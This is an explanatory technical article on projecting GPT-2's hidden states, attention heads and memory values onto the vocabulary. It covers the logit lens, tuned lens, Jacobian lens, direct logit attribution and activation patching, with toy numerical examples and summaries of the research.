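# Reading attention heads and memory values as words: projecting GPT internals onto the vocabulary to trace information flow

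## How GPT-2 predicts a word and how its vectors are read as words

Vocabulary projection is a method for interpreting language models by turning their internal vectors into ranked lists of words. A GPT model computes with vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At the end, it multiplies one of them by a *decoding matrix* to give a score to every word that could come next. Researchers can apply the same multiplication to earlier vectors, or to the model's weights, and see which words score highest. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what computation a trained network carries out.

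In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the idea as the *logit lens* and tried it on the vectors that pass between the layers of GPT-2, a model OpenAI published in 2019. A logit is a word's score before it is converted into a probability. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) applied the lens within the attention mechanism, to the vectors that GPT-2 retrieves from earlier words. They also built a tool that draws a single run of the model as a graph with a word on every node.

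GPT-2 is old, but people still study it, partly because its weights are public and it is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Everything below is about GPT-2 unless another model is named.

### From a prompt to a probability

One of Katz and Belinkov's example prompts is "The capital of Japan is the city of", for which the expected next word is "Tokyo". GPT-2 first splits the text into *tokens*, mostly words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Here each of the eight words is one token. An *embedding matrix* $E$ holds one vector for each vocabulary token, with 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. The model looks up each prompt token's vector and adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the token's first *hidden state*, the vector the model holds for that token at that point in the computation.

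The hidden states then go through a stack of blocks, 12 in the smallest model and 48 in the largest. A block has two parts, an attention sub-block and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP (also called the feed-forward network). Each of them computes a new vector from the hidden state $h$ and adds it to what was there before:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{ln}_1(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{ln}_2(h'))$$

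Here $\mathrm{ln}_1$ and $\mathrm{ln}_2$ are layer norms, a rescaling step defined below. Attention also uses the hidden states of earlier tokens, which this notation omits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the sub-blocks have added so far. It stays a plain sum because GPT-2 normalises only the copy that enters each sub-block, whereas GPT-1 normalised the total itself after every addition. The lecture slides *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners GPT 2* (2025) point out that GPT-2 moved layer norm to the input of each sub-block.

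Attention is the only step that moves information from one token's position to another's. From each token's normalised hidden state $x$ the model computes a *query* $q = xW_Q$, a *key* $k = xW_K$ and a *value* $v = xW_V$, and cuts all three into equal slices, one for each *attention head*. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads per block, so a slice has 64 coordinates. Suppose that the model is now processing the last token, "of". Head $j$ takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, including "Japan". It divides the results by the square root of the slice's length and passes them through a softmax, which converts any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These weights $a_{ji}$ are the *attention scores*. The head's result is the weighted sum of the values:

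$$A_j = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ji}\, v_{ji}$$

Katz and Belinkov call the vectors $v_{ji}$ *memory values*. The model computed them while processing earlier tokens, stored them, and now recalls them. Researchers also use "memory" for the weights of the MLP, but those are the same for every prompt, whereas the memory value that a head computes from "Japan" depends on the text before "Japan".

One more matrix, $W_O$, carries the result back to the residual stream. Papers usually describe this step as gluing the heads' results end to end and multiplying the long vector by $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues show that one can equally well give each head its own slice of the matrix and add up the products:

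$$\mathrm{Attn} = \mathrm{Concat}(A_1,\dots,A_H)\,W_O = \sum_j A_j W_O^{\,j}$$

The computation is the same, but each head's contribution is now a separate full-length vector in the sum, so a researcher can examine it on its own.

The MLP processes each token position separately. It multiplies the normalised hidden state by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function $f$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix: $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xFF_1)FF_2$. The function $f$ outputs four times as many numbers as the hidden state has coordinates, which is 3,072 in the smallest model and 4,096 in GPT-2 medium. Each of these numbers is the *activation* of one *MLP neuron*. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, a row of $FF_2$, and the MLP's output is the sum of these rows, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A neuron therefore always moves the hidden state along the same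 line, and the prompt determines only how far and in which of the two directions.

After the last block, the hidden state of the final token passes through one more layer norm, $\mathrm{ln}_f$, and the decoding matrix $D$ turns it into 50,257 scores. A softmax then gives token $w$ with score $s_w$ the probability $e^{s_w} / \sum_u e^{s_u}$. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Diehl's *GPT-2 in One Function* implements the whole model in about 70 lines of Python.

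### Layer norm

Layer norm takes a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and computes

$$\mathrm{ln}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2}$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number (the *gain* $g$), and adds another learned number to each (the *bias* $b$). Implementations add a tiny constant to the variance before taking the square root so that they never divide by zero.

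Layer normalization first gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, or about 27.7 in the smallest GPT-2. The gain can then stretch some coordinates and shrink others nearly to zero, and the bias adds the same vector for every input.

Mean subtraction, gain and bias together multiply the input by a constant matrix and add a constant vector, and Elhage and colleagues note that one can fold them into the weights that come next. The divisor $\sigma$, however, depends on all the coordinates of the input, which causes most of the trouble with reading parts of a hidden state.

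### Why the middle of the computation might be readable

GPT-2's decoding matrix is the transpose of its embedding matrix, $D = E^\top$, so the score of "Tokyo" is the dot product of the normalised hidden state with the input embedding of "Tokyo". A forum reply under the heading *Maybe lm_head was set to be equal to wte transpose?* traces this to OpenAI's code, which uses one variable for both matrices. Modular's programming tutorial *Language model head* gives the matrix's size as 38.6 million entries in the smallest model, more than any matrix inside the blocks.

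GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the first and last vectors in the residual stream make sense as tokens by construction. Every block in between only adds to the same running sum, which suggests that the middle vectors can be decoded in the same way. nostalgebraist decoded them and found that the results made intuitive sense.

GPT-2's middle vectors did not have to decode to sensible words. In nostalgebraist's counterexample, every layer of a model first rotates its input in some arbitrary way. Such a model could produce exactly GPT-2's outputs without losing any information, but its middle vectors would decode to nonsense. The post gives two reasons why training would tend to avoid this. The connections around each sub-block make leaving the vector unchanged the easiest thing to learn, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours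 many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons are plausible, but neither guarantees readable vectors. The readings are often poor in early layers, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found the method unreliable for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

The shared matrix also makes the readings ambiguous. If we decode the embedding of "Japan" at the input, the top token will usually be "Japan" itself, because a vector tends to have a large dot product with itself. If we decode the last hidden state, the top token is the model's prediction for the *next* word. When "Japan" is the top token at a layer in between, it could be a trace of a word already in the prompt or a candidate for the next word, and the projection doesn't distinguish between them.

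The transpose also does not undo the embedding. With 50,257 token vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and a hidden state that points towards one token's vector will also give high scores to tokens with nearby vectors. This is one reason to look at the top ten or fifty tokens of a projection instead of only the first.

### The logit lens, with numbers

Katz and Belinkov write the lens as

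$$LL(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{ln}_f(x)\,D)$$

where $x$ can be any vector with as many coordinates as the hidden state. The formula treats $x$ as if it were the model's final hidden state. Nothing in it needs training.

A toy model with three coordinates and four tokens illustrates this. Let the gain be 1 and the bias 0 in every coordinate, and let the hidden state be $(3, 1, -1)$. The mean is 1, so centring gives $(2, 0, -2)$. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{8/3} \approx 1.63$, gives about $(1.22, 0, -1.22)$. Each token's score is the dot product of this vector with the token's vector.

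| Token | Token vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | (1, 0, −1) | 2.45 | 72% |
| London | (1, 1, 0) | 1.22 | 21% |
| the | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 6% |
| cat | (−1, 0, 1) | −2.45 | 0.5% |

Not everyone uses this exact formula. nostalgebraist's plots used the vectors after normalisation but before the learned gain and bias. A recent survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, leaves layer norm out of its definition and projects the raw vector. In the toy model, the raw scores for "Tokyo" and "London" are both 4, because the mean that centring would have removed raises the score for "London". Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, justify ignoring layer norm by arguing that normalisation changes a vector's magnitude but not its direction. That is true of the division by $\sigma$, but not of the centring,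 as the tie shows, or of a gain that differs between coordinates. How much this matters in practice depends on the trained weights. Katz and Belinkov report that when they dropped the final layer norm from GPT-2's projections, the top tokens looked out of place for the text.

The bias also affects the scores. If it were $(0, 1, 0)$ in the toy model, "London" and "the" would each gain one point in every reading, even of vectors unrelated to either word. A token that keeps appearing across unrelated projections may therefore come from the bias rather than the vectors.

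Doubling the hidden state to $(6, 2, -2)$ doubles both its mean and its standard deviation, so the normalised vector is again $(1.22, 0, -1.22)$ and "Tokyo" again gets 72%. Shrinking the original a hundredfold, to $(0.03, 0.01, -0.01)$, also gives 72% if we ignore the tiny constant under the root. The lens's output therefore depends on the vector's direction after centring, not on its length.

Discarding length is harmless for the model's final hidden state, since GPT-2 discards it there too. But when a component is about to be added to a sum, its influence depends mostly on its length. Suppose the rest of the residual stream is $(-3, 0, 3)$, which reads as "cat" with 89%. Adding the tiny vector $(0.03, 0.01, -0.01)$ leaves the reading at "cat", while adding $(300, 100, -100)$ changes it to "Tokyo". Yet through the lens alone, both additions read as "Tokyo" with 72%. A confident reading of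 an attention head or a neuron is therefore no evidence that it had much effect, and one has to check the vector's length separately.

### Readings of parts do not add up

The residual stream is a sum, but the lens readings of its terms do not add up to the reading of the whole, because layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation. For example, the hidden state $(3, 1, -1)$ is the sum of $u = (3, 0, -3)$ and $v = (0, 1, 2)$, which could be the outputs of two heads. After centring, $u$ and $v$ become $(3, 0, -3)$ and $(-1, 0, 1)$. Their standard deviations are about 2.45 and 0.82, while that of the full hidden state is about 1.63.

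| | Tokyo | London | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0 | −2.45 |
| $u$, own scale | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0 | −2.45 |
| $v$, own scale | −2.45 | −1.22 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Sum, own scales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$, shared scale | 3.67 | 1.84 | 0 | −3.67 |
| $v$, shared scale | −1.22 | −0.61 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Sum, shared scale | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0 | −2.45 |

Normalising each part separately scales $v$ up to the same length as $u$, so the two cancel exactly. Their summed scores are a four-way tie, even though the whole vector clearly favours "Tokyo". Computing $\sigma$ once from the whole hidden state and dividing every part by it avoids this. The scores then add up, apart from small rounding differences.

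This second procedure is *direct logit attribution*. For a hidden state that is a sum of components $c$, the score of token $w$ with decoding vector $D_w$ splits into

$$s_w = \sum_c \frac{g \odot (c - \mu_c)}{\sigma} \cdot D_w \;+\; b \cdot D_w$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the component's own coordinates and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the complete hidden state. The bias appears once, as a separate item. A component can be an attention head, an MLP neuron times its activation, or the original embedding. Unlike a lens reading, the result keeps the component's length, so a negligible vector gets a negligible share.

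The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a layer's attribution as the layer norm of that layer's output times the decoding matrix. Taken literally, this definition gives each layer a separate scale. That contradicts the textbook's rationale that the final scores are linear in the layers' outputs, since they are linear only when $\sigma$ is fixed.

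### What a head writes and where it attends

The lens can't be applied directly to memory values and head results, because they have 64 coordinates and the decoding matrix takes vectors with 768. The model multiplies a memory value by the head's slice of $W_O$ before adding it to the residual stream, so it makes sense to do the same multiplication before projecting.

The value matrix and the output matrix always act one after the other on the source token's hidden state, so they can be merged into a single matrix, $W_V^{\,j} W_O^{\,j}$, called the head's *OV product* (OV for output and value). This matrix is 768 by 768, but its outputs span at most 64 dimensions. Multiplying a source token's normalised hidden state by it gives what the head would add to the stream if it gave that token all of its attention.

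The query and key matrices merge in the same way into the *QK product*, $W_Q^{\,j}(W_K^{\,j})^\top$. With $x_t$ for the normalised hidden state of the current token and $x_i$ for that of an earlier one, the attention score before the softmax is proportional to

$$x_t\, W_Q^{\,j} (W_K^{\,j})^\top x_i^\top$$

The QK product determines which tokens a head attends to, and the OV product determines what it passes along from them. (These formulas omit GPT-2's small bias terms, as most of the literature does.) Elhage and colleagues stress that the two products are separable. Once the attention scores are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the source tokens' vectors.

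Projecting the OV side onto the vocabulary should reveal more than projecting queries and keys, because the OV output is added to the residual stream and eventually reaches the decoding matrix. Queries and keys are used only in dot products with each other, and nothing in the architecture ties their coordinates to the vocabulary.

### Observing and intervening

All of the readings so far are observations. The researcher copies a vector from the running model and decodes it without changing the run. Such a reading can show that the vector points towards "Tokyo", but it does not show whether the later layers use that information. Zhang and colleagues write that "Decodability is not causality" about probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's vectors, but the point applies equally to the lens. Katz and Belinkov say that their methods use no causal techniques, and they leave interventions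 to later work.

To intervene means to change something inside the run and see how it affects the output. In an *ablation*, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. The choice matters for components that output nearly the same vector every time. Zeroing such a component's output removes a constant that later layers may rely on, while using the average keeps the constant and removes only what was specific to the prompt.

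*Activation patching* replaces the component's output with its value from a different run. van Duijn and colleagues describe the usual arrangement. A clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". A corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in" or adds random noise to the embedding of "Eiffel", and the answer "Paris" goes away. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with a single vector copied over from the clean one, and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

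$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If "Paris" has a probability of 80% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 45% after the patch, the effect is 0.5. The effect depends on the type of corruption. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves the information that the landmark is European, so a component that carries only that information would show no effect, while random noise might make it look important.

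Interventions take more compute than observations, since each component requires at least one extra run. But they also detect effects that direct logit attribution misses, because attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final scores. For example, a head in an early layer might write information that a later head depends on to attend to "Japan". Ablating the early head could then ruin the prediction of "Tokyo", even if that head's direct contribution to the word's score is close to zero.

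The disagreement can also go the other way, as it does in the toy model. With the shared scale, the contribution $v$ lowers the score of "Tokyo" by 1.22 points. Based on this and its shares in the other scores, removing $v$ should raise the probability of "Tokyo" from 72% to 84%. But actually removing $v$ changes the hidden state to $(3, 0, -3)$ and the final layer norm's divisor from 1.63 to 2.45, and the probability of "Tokyo" stays at 72%.

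## Hidden states between layers: what the plain projection shows and misses

The main example in *interpreting GPT* runs the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks, on part of the abstract of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The post shows the readings in a table with a column for each token of the text and a row for every second block, starting from the bottom. Each cell contains the token with the highest score at that depth. The top row holds GPT-2's actual predictions, so reading up a column shows which tokens scored highest before the final prediction.

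Many of the wrong guesses in the intermediate blocks make sense. After "an aut", the top token is "oreceptor" for some blocks before it changes to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token is "million" and later a comma, while the abstract continues with "billion". Very early blocks sometimes give nonsense such as "Garland", but later blocks tend to give words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of GPT-2's final top token at each depth. At most positions, that token ranked near the top by the middle blocks, even where another token still ranked first.

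nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 has a fairly good guess by the middle of the computation and spends the later blocks refining it. Some of this convergence is unavoidable. After block 47 only one block's output is missing from the residual stream, so the reading will usually be close to the final one. The middle of the table is better evidence, because two dozen blocks have yet to add anything there and the leading tokens are already plausible continuations.

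Another example in the post fits the picture less well. The text's first sentence describes one thing people sometimes mean when they say "plasma". The second begins "Other times, when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicts that last word. The word ranks poorly until the last few blocks, even though "when people say" is an exact repeat. At the position of the first "plasma", however, the token itself keeps an unusually good rank through the layers, which may be how a late attention head can still copy it. nostalgebraist suggests that GPT-2 preserves rare tokens for this purpose, but notes that it did not preserve "G" and "PT" well in the other text.

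The post also measured how far each layer's reading is from the final prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p_w \log_2 \frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

KL divergence is zero if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same, and large if $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. By this measure, the reading after the first block was already closer to the final output than to the input token. nostalgebraist at first took this to mean that GPT-2 discards its input at once. But KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and when commenters asked for the comparison from the input's side, the jump away from the input turned out to be much smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, out of 50,257, so a good deal of the input survives below the top-ranked tokens.

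### Where the readings stop making sense

In other model families the table can be nearly useless. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with a modified lens that runs the model's last block before decoding. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

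The reason is easiest to see if we write the final hidden state as an intermediate one plus everything that comes after it. With $F_i$ for what block $i$ adds,

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \sum_{i \ge \ell} F_i(h_i)$$

The logit lens decodes $h_\ell$ alone, which treats the sum of the later blocks' updates as zero. This biases the result if those blocks add roughly the same large vector for every prompt, because the decoding matrix was trained on hidden states that include that vector.

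The intermediate state may also use different coordinates from the final one, as in nostalgebraist's counterexample of a model that rotates its vectors. In the toy model of the previous section, a final hidden state of $(3, 1, -1)$ decodes to "Tokyo" with 72% probability. If an earlier layer stores the same information with the first and third coordinates swapped, as $(-1, 1, 3)$, the lens decodes it to "cat" with 89% probability.

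Belrose and colleagues looked for such changes in Pythia 12B by computing which coordinates of the hidden state vary together at each layer. Two outlier dimensions, coordinates with far larger values than the others, appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those removed, the patterns still become gradually less similar as the distance between layers grows. In the models they examined, the pattern at the final layer often differs sharply from those just before it. These differences are a problem for a method that decodes every layer with the final layer's matrix.

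They also found that the lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's real output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. Successive estimates of the same prediction could be vague in early layers without being skewed in this way. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. They argue that a rational agent's beliefs should not shift in a predictable direction, so it's hard to regard these readings as beliefs that the model updates from layer to layer.

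### Training a correction for each layer

The *tuned lens* keeps the model's own layer norm and decoding matrix but first applies a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$, one pair for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = LL(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The vector can supply the average of what the later blocks would have added, and the matrix can undo changes of coordinates. In the toy example, $A_\ell$ would swap the first and third coordinates back, and the reading would be "Tokyo" again.

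Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and start every $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, so that the untrained lens is the logit lens. They then run text through the model and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They train the lens only on the model's own output, not on the correct next tokens, which could teach it facts the model doesn't know. For the smallest GPT-2, each layer needs about 590,000 new parameters, less than 2% of the number in a separate decoding matrix.

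The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token; a value of 10 is as bad as guessing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens was also much less biased in GPT-Neo-2.7B. A lens trained for one layer works fairly well on neighbouring layers without retraining, but its performance dropped more when the two layers' hidden states had less similar patterns of variation (the rank correlation between similarity and the drop was −0.78). This supports the explanation that coordinates drift with depth.

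The training should lower perplexity, so it matters whether the readings are also useful for something else. One of the paper's experiments compares how many layers Pythia 12B needs before its top answer stops changing with how long the model took to settle on that answer during training. Questions it learned late should need more layers. The table shows the rank correlations for some of the 11 tasks.

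| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.156 | 0.347 |

The tuned lens did better on eight of the 11 tasks, but the logit lens was good enough on several and clearly better on RTE. In another experiment, the researchers took prompts from nine tasks, added an instruction to print a wrong answer, and tried to detect the altered prompts from the sequence of lens readings across layers. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, one detector had a perfect score with the tuned lens but scored 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. However, a detector that used a middle layer's raw hidden state, without converting it to words, was at least as good on eight of the nine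 tasks.

The paper uses a causal test to check whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. An optimiser searches for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changes the lens's reading most, where removing a direction means replacing the state's component along it with its average. It then finds the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers remove each direction from the hidden state and run the model's remaining blocks to see how the output changes. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

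A related test in Pythia 160M checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. It replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, then compared the resulting shifts in probabilities. At every layer, the shifts agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. For both lenses, they agreed better at late layers than at early ones.

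Around the same time, Din and colleagues proposed a similar method that uses linear shortcuts from earlier to later layers. Sakarvadia and colleagues (2023) trained lenses for individual attention heads and called their method Attention Lens.

### Interim guesses, or answers the layer has not reached?

Katz and Belinkov knew of the tuned lens but kept the plain one because they wanted to see the model's interim hypotheses. A trained lens may perform some of the later layers' computation itself. Suppose that at some layer the hidden state for "The capital of Japan is the city of" represents "Japan" and "capital", and that a later block retrieves "Tokyo". The lens is trained to match the final output, so if a linear map can produce "Tokyo" from "Japan" and "capital", the lens will tend to learn it. The lens would then show "Tokyo" at a layer where GPT-2 has not yet retrieved the name.

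Linear maps can at least sometimes retrieve related facts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite work by Hernandez and colleagues in which a linear map for the relation "plays instrument" produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis". Gurnee and colleagues also report that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, and they found it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting internal computation.

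The causal test of the tuned lens doesn't rule out the possibility that the lens computes an answer before the model does. If the lens has learned to turn "Japan" into "Tokyo", removing the "Japan" direction will ruin the answer in both the lens and the model, and the two effects will correlate as the test requires. The test shows that the lens reads information the model needs, but only a different experiment could show that the model has already computed "Tokyo" at that layer. Training the lens on the model's own output doesn't settle this either. It stops the lens from learning facts that the whole model lacks, but the lens can still learn facts that only the later blocks supply.

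The plain lens therefore seems the better choice for Katz and Belinkov's purpose. They want to know which component wrote "Tokyo" into the residual stream, and a lens that itself adds the word would point them to the wrong component. But the plain lens misses whatever the model encodes in other coordinates, so the model may still have the answer at a layer whose list doesn't include "Tokyo".

### Letter counting: a correct answer that gets lost

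Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied a task in which models seem to have the answer but do not output it. The 10,000 prompts ask how many times a letter occurs in a word, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and are balanced between the answers 1, 2 and 3. They tested twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the LLaMA 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while LLaMA's answers were spread almost evenly over the three.

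The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states to recover the correct count. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time at most layers in all models, on words that were not in the training data. They did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and their accuracy stayed below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B. Classifier accuracy did not depend on whether the model went on to answer correctly.

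To find where the count gets lost, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to around 100 prompts that the model got wrong and tracked

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{the model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

The gap opened mostly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP widened it by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9, and the last layer's MLP by 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, almost all of the gap, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern. The paper calls these components a *negative circuit* that suppresses the correct answer.

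The numbers support a weaker claim than that. On prompts the model gets wrong, the gap must be positive by the final layer, so some layer must open it. The gap will also tend to open late if the lens gives all three digits little probability in earlier layers, as expected from a method that reads early layers badly. An MLP that promotes "1" regardless of the prompt would produce the same gap without acting on the correct count. Activation patching offers some independent support, since restoring the clean output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made the answer worse by 10 to 15% of the full effect. The paper found no heads that specialise in carrying the count to the end of the prompt.

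The classifiers recovered the count midway through the models, but the logit lens did not. A classifier can find any linear trace of the count, even one that doesn't resemble the token "2", so the models might hold the count in a form that could never have become the answer.

A clearer case of an early answer that disappears comes from the tuned lens paper. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts with wrongly labelled examples before the question. Answers read from an early layer were more accurate than the final output, where accuracy had dropped to chance. The better answers came directly from the lens, but it was a trained lens. The logit lens was too unreliable in these models to reproduce the result.

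### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues try to correct for changing coordinates without training a map to predict the output. They make use of the *Jacobian*, a matrix of derivatives that gives, for a tiny change in each coordinate of the hidden state at layer $\ell$, the resulting change in each coordinate of the final hidden state. They average this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over the positions $t$ where one could make the change, and over the same and all later positions $t'$ where it could have an effect:

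$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{ln}_f(J_\ell h)\,D)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. In the toy model with swapped coordinates, a nudge to the first coordinate at the early layer would move the third coordinate at the end, so $J_\ell$ would contain the swap and the lens that uses it would undo the swap. This lens should be less prone than the tuned lens to turning "Japan" into "Tokyo", because $J_\ell$ is averaged over many unrelated texts, and in most of them a push towards "Japan" doesn't make the model more likely to say "Tokyo".

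For each vocabulary token, the method finds a direction at each layer. Moving the hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely to output the token, now or later. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the readings of intermediate layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Opus 4.5, the readings for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" show 21, then 42, and then 49.

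The researchers then swapped the amounts of the hidden state that lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5. The model appears to use the concept before it has the answer, because swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This timing is evidence that the swap does not work merely by changing some "8" already contained in the "spider" direction.

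Another experiment tested whether changing the model's answer depends on these word-like directions or whether any representation of the concept works as well. The researchers averaged the hidden states from various prompts that imply the same concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into a combination of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant word directions at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the word directions at later layers.

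These interventions show that the model uses the information the lens reveals. The term *global workspace* in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The results about hidden steps don't depend on that analogy.

Results from the Jacobian lens suggest limits to what any vocabulary reading can find. In the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. Word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the hidden states. The lens also has only one direction per token, so its readings of a transcript about blackmail contained the fragment "black".

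A task related to letter counting shows that useful information can lie outside the vocabulary. When asked to continue a passage with lines of fixed width, Sonnet 4.5 broke the line at about the right column, which requires some running count of characters. No numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on the line break. When the model was asked how many characters the line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So the model has the count in both cases but puts it into word-like form only when it needs to report it or compute with it.

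Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens "quite useful in practice". It agreed closely with the other lens in the last several layers and captured much of the same structure in earlier layers, though less reliably.

### Computing away from the vocabulary

The middle of the network may be hard to decode because training favours representations that are. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine models of about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from different random starting points and examined the five whose training succeeded. He projected the output of each attention and MLP sub-block onto the vocabulary and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. Attention outputs lay between 75° and 96° from the final scores at every layer, so they barely favoured the eventual prediction. MLP outputs stayed near 85° through most of the network and turned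 to about 55° at the end. The model's final top token moved into first place and stayed there from layer 9.2 of 12 on average, and at 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer.

Oskin's explanation is that attention averages vectors from many positions, so if those vectors carried next-token predictions, averaging would blur the predictions together. To test this, he rotated the value vectors of a trained model slightly towards the vocabulary directions that the output uses. A 10° rotation increased the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and a 20° rotation 84 times as much. At 40° the ratio was only 16, because a rotation that large damages the model in any direction. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of averaging over positions, the ratios at 10° and 20° fell to 1.05 and 1.14, so the harm came from the mixing, consistent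 with his explanation.

These angles are evidence against the idea that each attention block moves the current prediction a little closer to the final one. In these 12-layer models, much of the computation before layer 9 seems to gather information, and the MLPs add most of the answer near the end. Attention outputs may still be readable as words. GPT-2 has many more token vectors than dimensions, and any vector will raise the scores of some tokens, apart from some directions that have almost no effect on the decoded scores. An attention output that decodes to "Japan" and other country names could be at right angles to final scores that favour "Tokyo".

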